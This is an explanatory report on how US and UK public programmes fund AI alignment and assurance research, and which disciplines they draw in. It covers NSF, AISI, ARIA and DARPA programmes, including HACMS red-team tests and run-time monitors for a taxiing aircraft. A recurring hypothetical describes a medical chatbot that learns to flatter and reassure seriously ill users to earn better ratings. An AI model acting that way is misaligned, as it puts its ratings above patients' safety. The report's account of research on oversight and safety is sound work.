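# Government funding for AI alignment research and its choice of disciplines

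## What the public programmes are and how they award money

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system act as its developers and users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. AI companies do some of this work, and philanthropies pay for some of it. Since 2023 the American and British governments have also run grant programmes for alignment and for AI safety more broadly.

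Governments have funded the obvious candidates for alignment research, those who train and test AI models, but they have also sought out mathematicians, economists, psychologists and social scientists. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, runs a fund called the Alignment Project. AISI reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that the fund's first 60 grants went to fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Which disciplines should public alignment money support, and why have governments so often looked beyond the people who experiment on models? Both questions concern disciplinary reach, the range of academic fields that a funder invites in its call and then pays for. A funder can invite economists and end up paying computer scientists, so the call alone doesn't show which fields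 get the money.

### Four kinds of research, and one chatbot

The British government's working definition of alignment is steering advanced AI systems to "reliably act as we intend them to" (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides this work into stopping an AI system from taking dangerous actions even if it tries to, and designing systems that do not try to.

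Suppose a developer trains a medical advice chatbot partly on users' ratings. Because users like to hear that they are fine, the chatbot may learn to reassure people who ought to see a doctor, which nobody intended. An alignment researcher would ask how to train it to give its best medical judgement even when a soothing answer would earn a better rating. A doctor could catch the fault in today's chatbot by reading transcripts. That check would fail for a system that knew more medicine than any doctor, which is the case alignment researchers worry about most.

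Empirical machine learning research studies AI models by training them, testing them and measuring the results. A researcher might ask whether the chatbot reassures anxious users more often than calm ones with the same symptoms, and whether retraining removes this habit or only suppresses it during tests. To find out, the researcher would run a few thousand paired conversations, retrain the model and run them again. The results are numerical and, strictly, apply only to the models and conversations in the experiment.

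Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating exactly what a system must do, which is called a specification, and proving that it does so. Assurance is justified confidence, from proof or other evidence, that the system meets its specification. The researcher might ask whether the chatbot could ever recommend a dose above the safe limit for the patient's weight. A proof would cover every possible input, including those no tester thought of. In practice the researcher would probably prove something about a small, ordinary program that checks each dose before the patient sees it, because proofs about large neural networks are much harder. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) acknowledged in the synopsis of its grant programme *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* that verifying learned components for all possible inputs "may be difficult, if not impossible". A rule such as "never reassure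 someone who is seriously ill" is also harder to specify than a dose limit, because somebody first has to say precisely what counts as reassurance.

Sociotechnical research studies a technology together with the people and institutions that use and govern it. For example, a researcher might study whether nurses stop double-checking a chatbot's advice once their clinic installs it, and who is responsible for the harm when the advice is wrong. Interviews, fieldwork and legal analysis help answer these questions more than access to the model does. The British government has used the term for its own grants. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) offers funding for "sociotechnical research", and *Systemic Safety Grants*, AISI's official listing of the same scheme, directs applicants to the systems and infrastructure in which AI models operate.

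### Who decides

A public research programme normally begins with a call for proposals (a "solicitation" in the US), a document that sets out what research the funder will pay for and who may apply. The programmes differ mostly in what happens after the call.

Officials at NSF, which funds basic research across American universities, make awards largely on the advice of panels of researchers, who judge each proposal for its intellectual merit and broader impacts. Three divisions of NSF's computing directorate issued the call for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* in February 2023, with deadlines that May and the following January. A learning-enabled system is any system, such as a vehicle or a chatbot, with components produced by machine learning. NSF announced the first awards later in 2023, and the trade news site ExecutiveGov reported that they totalled $10.9m for 11 projects.

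AISI used this process for its Systemic AI Safety Grants. It chose the subject, but two established British funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, led the review. Peer reviewers sifted the applications before an expert panel considered them. AISI received more than 300 applications and made 20 awards. The scheme was open to applicants from every field and career stage, and AISI's listing said one aim was to reach "groups we have little awareness of or so far underestimated".

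In a second model, a single programme director designs a research programme and chooses its projects, with more discretion than a panel has. NSF also has "program directors", but they work from panel reviews. The best-known example of the model is the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which calls its directors program managers. Britain set up its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) along similar lines. According to ARIA's *Funding opportunities*, each director is in charge of the "review, selection, and funding" of a whole portfolio, typically worth £10m to £100m, whose projects should work together.

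A director can also cancel planned work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the team running this £59m programme on mathematical guarantees for AI turned away from one of its three planned lines of work in late 2025. The team later cancelled a second call for applications in physical systems such as energy grids, because frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) had improved faster than it had projected. Existing projects in that line kept their funding to their scheduled end, and the team considered extensions for a few. The programme's founding director, David Dalrymple, had meanwhile become its technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over. A panel-run scheme could hardly have changed course so quickly, but researchers who had been preparing for the second call lost the chance to apply.

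AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF launched together in June 2026 to improve AI for national security, does not fit either model neatly. It has a DARPA program manager, Matthew Marge. But the research challenges came out of meetings with frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), and a Governing Council picks the winners. GovSignals, the company that operates the programme's website, sets out the steps in *About AI Forge*:

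- A nonprofit, Riverside Research, posts the call to universities that have joined a members' forum.
- Each university may send one abstract of up to five pages, on one challenge.
- The council invites a selection of teams to a pitch day and chooses among them.
- Riverside Research negotiates the contracts, and each team has 12 months before it must demonstrate its results.

The sponsors plan to revisit the challenges every six months. That is very quick by the standards of NSF, whose two deadlines for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems were nearly eight months apart.

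AISI is a third model, a government research institute that writes its own agenda and pays outsiders to work on it. Its staff also do alignment and security research, so they have their own views about which problems matter, and they stay involved. According to AISI's *Grants* page, shortlisted applicants to the Challenge Fund, a smaller scheme for AI security and safety, each revise their proposal with an AISI "research sponsor" before the final decision. AISI then pays successful applicants monthly in arrears against milestones.

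The Alignment Project worked in a similar way on a larger scale. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. Its team helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60 to fund, about one in thirteen of the original applications. The team's help is probably valuable to an economist or a complexity theorist new to alignment, since the hard part may be finding a version of the problem that suits their tools. It also means the institute's view of alignment influences what newcomers study.

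Governments sometimes fund these programmes with partners. NSF ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures, the foundation behind it. The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15m and reached £27m by February 2026. OpenAI gave £5.6m of that, about a fifth. The project's larger coalition also includes Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, and public bodies from Canada and Australia. At the launch, the news site Transformer reported in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Amazon and Anthropic would supply computing resources and that private investors would offer venture capital.

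Some of the money in this public fund comes from companies whose models the research is about. Transformer also noted that Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor on the project's advisory board, sits on OpenAI's board. Outsiders can't easily judge whether any of this has affected the choice of projects. The published selection criteria were relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability.

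### The programmes as of December 2026

HigherGov's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) lists $20m of planned funding for the programme, nearly twice the total of the first awards. The British government announced £8.5m for the Systemic AI Safety Grants in *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* but put only £4m into the first phase. The £5m for the Challenge Fund is also the government's announced budget, and AISI may have spent a different amount. The sponsors of AI Forge have given a size per project but no overall total. DARPA first gave a range of $750,000 to $3m or more per project, and the first cycle then capped budgets at $1.5m.

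| Programme | Sponsor | Years | Total money | Grant size | Who may apply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF, with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | Calls in 2023 and 2024 | $20m planned | About $1m on average in the first round | Chiefly US universities | Closed; at least one grant runs to July 2027 |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA | From 2024 | £59m | £2.5m to £3.5m for each "Blue Team" in the 2026 cybersecurity call | Research teams, including companies | Running, with a narrower aim since May 2026 |
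| Systemic AI Safety Grants | AISI, with UK research councils | Call in 2024, grants from 2025 | £8.5m announced, £4m in the first phase | Up to £200,000 over 12 months | UK-based universities, companies and civil society groups, in any field | Closed after 20 awards |
| AISI Challenge Fund | AISI | Call in 2025 | £5m | £50,000 to £200,000 | Universities and non-profits, in the UK and abroad | Closed to applications since August 2025 |
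| Alignment Project | AISI and an international coalition | From July 2025 | £27m | £50,000 to £1m | Universities, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams worldwide | Closed to applications; 60 projects funded |
| AI Forge | DARPA and NSF | From June 2026 | No overall sum announced | Up to $1.5m in the first cycle | US universities and military academies | First cycle closed; second-cycle challenges published |

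Safeguarded AI's £59m (about $79m, spread over several years) is large by the field's standards. Transformer, which Open Philanthropy funds, counted about $12m in Open Philanthropy grants for technical alignment and oversight work in 2024. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports a little over $5m for 11 projects from an industry-backed fund. Neither private figure includes what AI companies spend on their own safety researchers.

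The programmes also differ in who can apply. According to ResearchConnect, the Alignment Project took applications from universities, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams worldwide. AI Forge admits only American universities and military academies, excludes the national laboratories, and requires each project leader to be a US citizen or permanent resident. DARPA still received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities to register their interest.

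The status of these programmes has changed quickly. In February 2026 the British government promised a second round of the Alignment Project for that summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* site now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expects to run other academic grants. By the autumn of 2026, the British calls open to the widest range of fields had all closed, and the two programmes still recruiting were more specialised. ARIA was taking proposals until 31 October for cybersecurity work based on formal methods, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice. AI Forge had published its second set of challenges, which GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* groups under interpretability (working out why a model does what it does), control, robustness against attack, and assurance.

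## Defence programmes and the demand for assured autonomy

Armed forces wanted evidence of the safety of autonomous machines years before NSF or AISI offered grants for it. A military buyer has to certify a vehicle or weapon before troops can use it, and the certifier needs to know how it will behave in untested conditions, which testing alone rarely shows. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a DARPA briefing for prospective applicants, cited a RAND Corporation estimate that showing a self-driving car to be safe by traditional testing would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6bn.

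Certification rules for aircraft software also require more than a good test score. The developer must show that a program does what its requirements say and nothing else. With ordinary software, testers can look for code that their tests never ran and ask what it is for. Cofer (2020) pointed out in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that this doesn't work for a neural network, because nobody can trace its code back to a requirement. A network may pass 999 tests in 1,000 and still behave unexpectedly in some conditions, such as cloudy weather, and nobody can tell from the score when that will happen.

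### HACMS

In the 2010s, DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) paid formal methods researchers to rewrite the software of drones, helicopters and cars so that a remote attacker could not take control. The programme was about hacking rather than machine learning. The work ran in three 18-month phases, according to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017). Researchers developed their methods on open-source vehicles, and experts with access to proprietary vehicles then applied the methods to those vehicles. The aircraft were a hobbyist quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots.

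Before any rewriting, DARPA gave professional hackers, the "red team", six weeks with the vehicles, their documents and their source code. The red team took over the quadcopter in mid-flight. The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code, by the count in DARPA's *HACMS*. They did not try to prove that the quadcopter was "secure", which would be very hard to specify. They proved narrower properties:

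- The software is memory safe, which rules out a large family of common attacks.
- The quadcopter drops any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- Any valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually gets to the motor controller.

The red team had another six weeks with the new version and could not break in.

The second phase was a harder test. Real vehicles carry a lot of software that nobody will verify, so the researchers added an unverified camera application. They isolated it in its own partition using seL4, a microkernel (the core of an operating system) with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification. This time the red team started with full administrator rights inside that partition. They destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, but they couldn't get out of the partition or disturb the flight. DARPA later repeated the attack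 on the Little Bird with two test pilots aboard, who noticed no difference in how it flew.

The hackers failed just where the proofs implied they would, which makes the results stronger evidence than a few six-week attempts by one red team would otherwise be. But DARPA had ruled out physical attacks and assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and Fisher and colleagues stress that a proof guarantees nothing if its assumptions are false. They give the example of CompCert, a formally verified compiler in which testers found bugs, both in a part that the proof didn't cover and in its model of the hardware.

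Proof also took a lot of work. The seL4 team spent two person-years designing and writing about 10,000 lines of code, 11 proving the code correct, and nine more on better tools. The proof ran to about 480,000 lines. One lesson Fisher and colleagues drew was "Don't verify all code", meaning that developers should prove the parts that limit damage and isolate the rest.

DARPA has since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Fisher says the programme's success led Congress to include a clause in a defence authorization act directing the Pentagon to study the tools.

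### Assured Autonomy

The HACMS quadcopter could fly without its camera software. DARPA set up Assured Autonomy for vehicles that need a camera to steer, which usually use a neural network to interpret the images. It planned three phases of the programme between 2018 and 2022.

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme aimed to provide "continual assurance" of learning-enabled cyber-physical systems, meaning physical machines with learned components. DARPA explains that developers provide this assurance provisionally at design time, then keep checking and updating it in operation as the system and its surroundings change. Existing safety standards assumed that a system stops learning once it is in service.

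The programme combined design-time verification, run-time monitoring and safety cases. Design-time verification means proving or testing as much as possible before the vehicle moves. The results usually hold only under certain conditions. For example, a team might show that a network judges distance to within half a metre as long as the images resemble its training images. Run-time monitoring checks whether such conditions still hold during operation. A safety case, which DARPA calls an "assurance case", is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers traditionally finish this document before deployment. Neema wanted software to re-evaluate it during operation, so that confidence in the system's safety would fall as soon as a monitor found that a condition no longer held.

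Neema also gave applicants some illustrative targets. Monitoring should use no more than 10% of the system's computing resources, and the number of physical trials should fall a thousandfold, from the usual 10,000–100,000 to 10–100.

The teams included Collins Aerospace, Boeing, the University of California, Berkeley, and the software company Galois. In *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues at Vanderbilt University set out to combine engineering models with data-driven methods and to keep the safety argument up to date while the system operates. The research challenges in Neema's briefing require formal methods, machine learning, control engineering and safety engineering. That is a wide range for a programme about neural networks, but none of the challenges concerns the people who would operate the vehicles.

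Boeing supplied one of the test systems, an experimental neural network called TaxiNet that guides a taxiing aircraft. TaxiNet uses images from a wing camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its heading, and a conventional controller uses those estimates to steer. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, wrote that requirement as a logical formula and used a flight simulator to look for violations. They varied the time of day, the clouds, the rain and the aircraft's starting position and angle. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 m from the centreline, they relaxed the requirement to allow it ten seconds to get within 1.5 m and stay there. It did so in 55.2% of more than 4,000 simulated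 runs, and left the runway in 9.1%.

Because the team had varied meaningful conditions, it could identify the causes of failure. TaxiNet performed badly in the early morning and at a point where another runway crossed. On clear afternoons the aircraft's own shadow caused errors, which disappeared when the researchers turned shadows off in the simulator. Every failure went away when they replaced the network's estimates with the true position, so the failures came from the network rather than the steering. Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to as much as 86% and cut runway departures to about 0.5%.

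Fremont and colleagues called the remaining 14% failure rate "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was only a prototype and the starting positions were deliberately awkward. The formal specification made the search for failures precise, but the result still came from testing and could not rule out other failures. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) later calculated the probability that a TaxiNet-guided aircraft would reach an error state. But the calculation used a simplified model of the aircraft, with position and steering divided into discrete steps.

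### A run-time assurance design, step by step

If nobody can prove that the network is right, engineers can still try to prove that its mistakes won't matter. Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace built a system of this kind for the taxiing problem:

1. The neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and the controller steers by that estimate.
2. Separate monitors work out the same position by conventional means. One uses GPS, another finds the painted line with traditional image processing, and a third tracks acceleration. A selector picks whichever has the smallest error at the moment.
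3. A contingency manager predicts where the aircraft would end up if it braked now, and orders NORMAL, SLOW or HALT.

The team generated the selector and the contingency manager automatically from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct. The network itself stays unverified.

Some numbers show how the third step works. The 1.5 m limit below is Boeing's, and the other figures are invented for illustration. An aircraft is taxiing at 5 m/s, about 10 knots, and pointing 2° away from the centreline. It takes half a second to react and then loses 1 m/s of speed every second, so it needs 15 m to stop. In that distance it drifts another 0.52 m sideways. The monitor's estimate may be wrong by up to 0.30 m. The contingency manager adds these up:

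worst-case distance from the centreline after stopping = estimated distance now + possible error + sideways drift while stopping

Suppose it orders SLOW, which halves the speed, when the total reaches 1.2 m, and HALT at 1.4 m. If the network never corrects its course, the following happens.

| Estimated distance now | Speed | Worst case after stopping | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 m | 5 m/s | 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.52 = 1.02 m | NORMAL |
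| 0.40 m | 5 m/s | 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.52 = 1.22 m | SLOW |
| 0.81 m | 2.5 m/s | 0.81 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 1.26 m | SLOW |
| 0.95 m | 2.5 m/s | 0.95 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 1.40 m | HALT |

The aircraft stops inside the limit even though the network was wrong throughout. Slowing down first also gives the network a chance to recover, because the total takes between four and five seconds to climb from 1.22 m to 1.40 m, compared with about one second at full speed. Cofer's team also wanted to avoid needless halts, since an aircraft stopped on a runway is a nuisance and sometimes a danger.

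To demonstrate the design, the team trained a network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe, and it did so again at noon with a network trained only on afternoon images. Two staged faults are too few to establish a failure rate. The proofs cover the logic but not the accuracy of the measurements. If the GPS were wrong by a metre instead of 0.30 m, the aircraft could still cross the limit even with the contingency manager working as specified. Engineers are still working on this weakness. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that estimates its own uncertainty, with a check that flags estimates incompatible with the runway's known shape.

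Cofer raised a more basic doubt about whether engineers can always build monitors and fallbacks that are simpler to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because GPS measures position independently of the camera and a stopped aircraft is fairly safe, but an aircraft in flight can't stop. For the programme's second phase, the Collins team designed a collision avoidance system that included a conventional avoidance function as well as the learned one.

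### Psychologists in the Explainable AI programme

The HACMS and Assured Autonomy teams mostly studied machines, but in Explainable AI, which ran from 2017 to 2021, DARPA also paid psychologists to study the people who use them. An intelligence analyst, for example, has to decide whether to believe a neural network's recommendation. According to Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016), DARPA asked for prototypes that show their reasons and for research on what makes an explanation work, such as whether a machine should use analogies or examples.

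DARPA picked 11 teams to build explainable systems and one, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, to work on psychology. According to *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), the psychology team reviewed theories of explanation in psychology and the philosophy of science, and advised the other teams on how to test their systems. It also developed measures of whether an explanation satisfies users, gives them an accurate picture of the system, improves their work and leads them to trust the system only when they should. In the planned experiments, people would do the same task with full explanations, partial explanations or none, and with a conventional system for comparison.

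DARPA had also asked the psychologists for a computational model of explanation, but this proved too ambitious and they delivered descriptive models instead. The programme's user studies had about 12,700 participants in total. Turek, the programme's manager, reported in a 2021 talk, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough, and they were more useful when the AI was wrong. Sometimes the effort of interpreting an explanation made people do worse, which a team would have missed if it had only checked whether its explanations were faithful to the model.

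DARPA's managers concluded that the most effective teams combined computer science with experimental psychology or the study of human-computer interaction. The managers had designed the programme themselves, and nobody ran a controlled comparison of mixed and unmixed teams. Still, the user studies revealed problems that the software developers could not have found by examining their models. Such studies have not become routine elsewhere. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory later found that developers of explainable AI often don't test their methods on people at all.

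### What civil programmes took over

The clearest link to civil funding is Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) introduced her as the British agency's incoming chief executive. In the same interview, David Dalrymple, then director of Safeguarded AI, cited HACMS as proof that formally verified software can be made secure. ARIA repeated the point in its May 2026 statement of Safeguarded AI's aims.

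Methods also passed from one programme to another, first within defence. Cofer's team checked its taxiing design with AGREE and Resolute, two tools that researchers at Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota had built for HACMS. ARIA's 2026 statement describes a similar arrangement of main controller, run-time monitor and backup controller, which its researchers might certify as a whole. Assured Autonomy can hardly be credited with that idea, since Cofer himself traced the approach to a 2017 industry standard and a 2013 Air Force report.

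The connection to NSF is looser. Fremont and colleagues acknowledged four NSF grants as well as Assured Autonomy money for their TaxiNet study, so both agencies were supporting the same research three years before NSF issued the call for its 2023 programme. That programme also shares the term "learning-enabled" with DARPA's, which by itself proves little.

### When nobody can write the safety condition down

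A critic could say that DARPA chose an easy case, because a requirement such as "Stay within 1.5 m of the centreline" fits on one line. Nobody can write such a simple requirement for a general-purpose model, which may give medical advice and then write software. If so, experience with drones and taxiing aircraft is a poor reason to spend alignment money on formal methods.

Aircraft engineers never fully specified safety either. The 1.5 m limit is a stand-in for the real danger. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) treats straying from the centreline as a hazard and running off the side of the runway as the accident. Somebody has to choose the limit, and a tighter one means more needless stops. The HACMS researchers also proved only a few important properties. A developer could do the same for a general-purpose model, for example by proving that an AI agent cannot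 send data out of the computer it runs on, without first defining good behaviour. The HACMS camera test is a useful precedent because the researchers assumed that an attacker already controlled one part of the system and proved that the other parts would stay secure. ARIA accepts that specifications contain choices about acceptable risk, and it wants economists and psychologists, among others, to help work out how the people affected should make those choices.

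This is a good answer where the harm has to pass through a narrow channel, such as a drug dose, a payment or a network connection. It is much weaker where the advice itself does the harm, as when the medical chatbot reassures someone who is seriously ill. Going silent is not a safe fallback there, because the patient needs to be told to go to hospital. Scale is also a problem. The taxiing network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) has just over two million parameters, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's. Fremont and colleagues could describe their test conditions with six variables, and nobody has a comparable list for conversations.

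DARPA has run into the same difficulty. In his 2021 talk, Turek asked how to evaluate decisions that have no right answer, such as a choice between courses of action that are all bad. He proposed giving the same scenarios to an AI system and a reference group of human decision-makers, then measuring how closely their choices match. He called this match alignment. The method might work where nobody can specify the right decision, but it would only give the certifier another test score.

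## The US National Science Foundation's call for safety with rigorous evidence

When NSF opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in February 2023, it let applicants decide what "safe" meant. They could study a robot, a hospital's diagnostic software or a language model, as long as they defined safety precisely and planned how to show that the system met the definition. NSF would consider the programme a success if developers could explain in plain terms why a system was safe to use in an unpredictable environment and support the explanation with rigorous evidence.

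### Money and partners

NSF planned to spend $10m in each of two years. A "Foundation" project could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and a "Synergy" project up to $1.5m over four. NSF expected to make at most five Foundation and four Synergy awards per deadline, which would total $10m if all were full-size. Synergy teams had to experiment on a real learning-enabled system, and NSF would return a Synergy proposal without review if it had no plan to do so.

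Open Philanthropy recommended a $5m grant to the programme, a quarter of the planned total. Since Open Philanthropy advises Good Ventures on its giving, this is probably the two partners' joint share. The partners could watch the review process and read the anonymised reviews, but NSF ran the review and chose the winners. It also barred the partners' employees from joining any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. If the partners influenced the choice of research, they probably did so when NSF was writing the call.

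### What a proposal had to contain

NSF required "end-to-end" safety but did not define it. The usual reading is that the guarantee must cover the whole system. Proving that a car's camera network is accurate isn't enough if the car can still hit someone. But Mallon (2023) reported in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* that Nikolai Matni, a grantee at the University of Pennsylvania, used the term for the whole process of designing and deploying a robot.

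NSF was also fairly flexible about evidence, accepting analysis supported by experiments, mathematical proof or both. It suggested that teams could base guarantees on data generated systematically from "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic)" conditions instead of verifying every possible input. A team could therefore promise that a vehicle would crash on fewer than one in 10,000 trips in heavy rain, without proving that it would never crash.

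Every proposal needed four labelled sections, and NSF returned any proposal that lacked one of them. The table gives two invented examples of how an applicant might have filled in these sections, one for the taxiing aircraft from DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme and one for a medical chatbot.

| Section | What NSF required | Taxiing aircraft | Medical chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | The parts of the system, and why they suit it | A neural network that estimates position from a camera, and a steering controller | A language model and a filter on its answers |
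| Rationale | The safety goal in plain language, and why it matters | Stay within 1.5 m of the centreline on 99.9% of runs | Wrongly reassure at most one in 1,000 patients who need hospital care |
| Safety plan | Assumptions about the environment, and a technique for establishing how far the system is safe | GPS error stays below 0.30 m; a verification tool checks the controller | Patients resemble those in the test data; doctors grade a random sample of answers |
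| Validation | A plan to confirm the guarantee through simulation, prototypes and real systems | A flight simulator, then an aircraft | Simulated patients, then a supervised trial in a clinic |

Some engineers already do work close to what the aircraft column describes. In control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by feedback, researchers start from assumptions about the environment and work out how the system can behave under them. Verification researchers routinely write specifications, and statisticians attach error bounds to their estimates. The work in the chatbot column is possible too, but somebody has to decide which patients count as typical and whose medical judgement is correct. The call was open to machine learning researchers, since NSF allowed safety goals based on experiments, but it asked them for assumptions and guarantees that many machine learning papers don't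 include.

NSF also ruled out projects that would make a system safer mainly by raising its accuracy on standard tasks. This probably kept out ordinary research on better models that was merely labeled as safety work. The exclusion also made technical sense, because a higher average score may hide the rare failures that matter most.

NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. It gave no reason, though it has long funded computer security separately. The exclusion mattered more for chatbots than for most robots, because users can do harm with a chatbot by jailbreaking it, or tricking it into ignoring its safeguards.

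### Alignment under another name

Parts of NSF's description of the programme would be familiar to any alignment researcher, though it does not use the word "alignment". NSF wanted to prevent "silent failures" as well as crashes and errors, and one of its examples was a system "competently achieving unintended objectives". The medical chatbot that learns to please its users fails in this way. Another example was a system that reports unjustified confidence when its inputs differ from its training data.

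NSF added that safety may sometimes require methods for "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models". Researchers could use these methods to find dangerous behaviour that external tests would miss, and could then change the model's internal logic directly. Applicants could have built alignment projects around either idea, but few did.

### The 20 awards

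The first round funded 11 projects, two more than NSF had expected. The ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, the programme for a 2025 meeting of grantees, lists talks on nine second-round projects. There may have been other second-round projects, because one first-round team, from Princeton, gave no talk at the meeting.

The table below counts each project once, under its lead university, even when several universities share the grant. "Field" means the lead investigators' main approach in the project, judged from its title, summary or slides. Their departments are a poor guide to this approach. For example, Tucker, writing for the University of Illinois, describes a project on safe learning led by Naira Hovakimyan, a professor of mechanical science and engineering. "System" means what the team planned to study or test its methods on, and "other" marks projects that name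 no particular system.

| Round | Lead university | Subject | Field | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wisconsin–Madison | Detecting inputs unlike the training data | Machine learning | Other |
| 1 | Princeton | A supervisor that monitors robots and intervenes | Control and verification | Robots and vehicles |
| 1 | Virginia Tech | Power systems in rare events | Control and verification | Other |
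| 1 | Michigan | Guarantees for learning by trial and error | Machine learning | Other |
| 1 | Pennsylvania | Robot learning guided by specifications | Control and verification | Robots and vehicles |
| 1 | Harvard | Theory of safety for generative AI | Machine learning | Language models |
| 1 | Illinois | Safe adaptation to unexpected changes | Control and verification | Robots and vehicles |
| 1 | Pennsylvania | Linking a robot's design to its deployment | Control and verification | Robots and vehicles |
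| 1 | Virginia | Stress tests for self-driving software | Control and verification | Robots and vehicles |
| 1 | Nebraska–Lincoln | Verifying neural networks in autonomous systems | Control and verification | Robots and vehicles |
| 1 | UCLA | Verifying AI that generates sequences, such as text | Control and verification | Language models |
| 2 | Cornell | Monitoring and safe learning for vehicles | Control and verification | Robots and vehicles |
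| 2 | Utah | Guarantees for goals learned from people | Machine learning | Other |
| 2 | Illinois | Editing information inside trained models | Machine learning | Other |
| 2 | Illinois | Neural networks for graph data | Machine learning | Other |
| 2 | Southern California | Safe teams of drones and vehicles | Control and verification | Robots and vehicles |
| 2 | New Hampshire | Robots that help older people at home | Machine learning | Robots and vehicles |
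| 2 | Oregon State | Aligning robots with human norms | Control and verification | Robots and vehicles |
| 2 | Purdue | Testing and repairing self-driving software | Control and verification | Robots and vehicles |
| 2 | Ohio State | How people and learning systems change each other | Machine learning | Other |

Eleven of the 20 projects concern robots or vehicles, and only two concern language models. Illinois's project on editing trained models may well have used language models, which would make three. The split by field is less certain. It favours control and verification (which here includes software testing) by 12 to eight, but Pennsylvania's project on robot learning and Oregon State's project both combine the two fields, and counting them on the other side would make the split even. However, Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) also say in *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe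 AI* that most of the grantees came from control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems, the engineering of machines with computers inside.

The second deadline was in January 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, yet none of the second-round projects is clearly about language models. The rules may have discouraged researchers in that field from applying, or the panels may have preferred other proposals. NSF does not publish the proposals it declines, so outsiders can't tell which.

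NSF had also named criminal justice and finance as areas of interest, but none of the 20 projects focuses on either. Ohio State's project comes closest to social science. In her slides, *Long-Term Safety for Human-AI Ecosystem*, Zhang (2025) cites economists' research on people who manipulated their data to qualify for a welfare programme, and studies what happens when a learning system trains on behaviour it has caused.

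### How three of the projects work

The project led by Nebraska, with Augusta University as its partner, is the closest to traditional verification. The researchers want to establish whether an autonomous system can break a safety rule and how likely it is to do so. *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* (Xiang, 2025) describes how, in the first year, Xiang's team made networks easier to check by splitting them up. The team replaced a single network of 200 neurons with several networks of 20 neurons, each of which handles one part of a movement. On a set of handwriting motions, this reduced the computing time to between 0.08% and 3.6% of what the single network needed and gave tighter limits on where the pen could go.

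Xiang's team then studied what happens when engineers compress a network to fit it into a small device. A compressed network may behave differently from the one they verified, so the team calculates the largest possible gap between the two:

ρ = max ‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖, over every allowed input x

Here f₁ is the original network and f₂ is the compressed one. As a made-up example, suppose engineers have proved that the original always keeps a robot arm at least 3 cm from a person, and that ρ is 1 cm. The compressed network is then guaranteed to keep the arm at least 2 cm away, and the engineers don't have to repeat the proof. The team tested this with eight compression methods on two image classifiers, the larger of which had only 16 trainable layers.

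Lindemann (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems*, accepts that verification does not scale to teams of drones or vehicles. He plans to verify a simplified model of the team and use statistics to estimate how much the real team may differ from the model. This would provide a guarantee that holds with a stated probability.

Matni and George Pappas, also at Pennsylvania, assume that a robot will sooner or later meet conditions its designers never thought of. Their project has two phases, which they repeat:

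1. Before deployment, they train the robot in varied simulated environments, including the worst conditions they can foresee.
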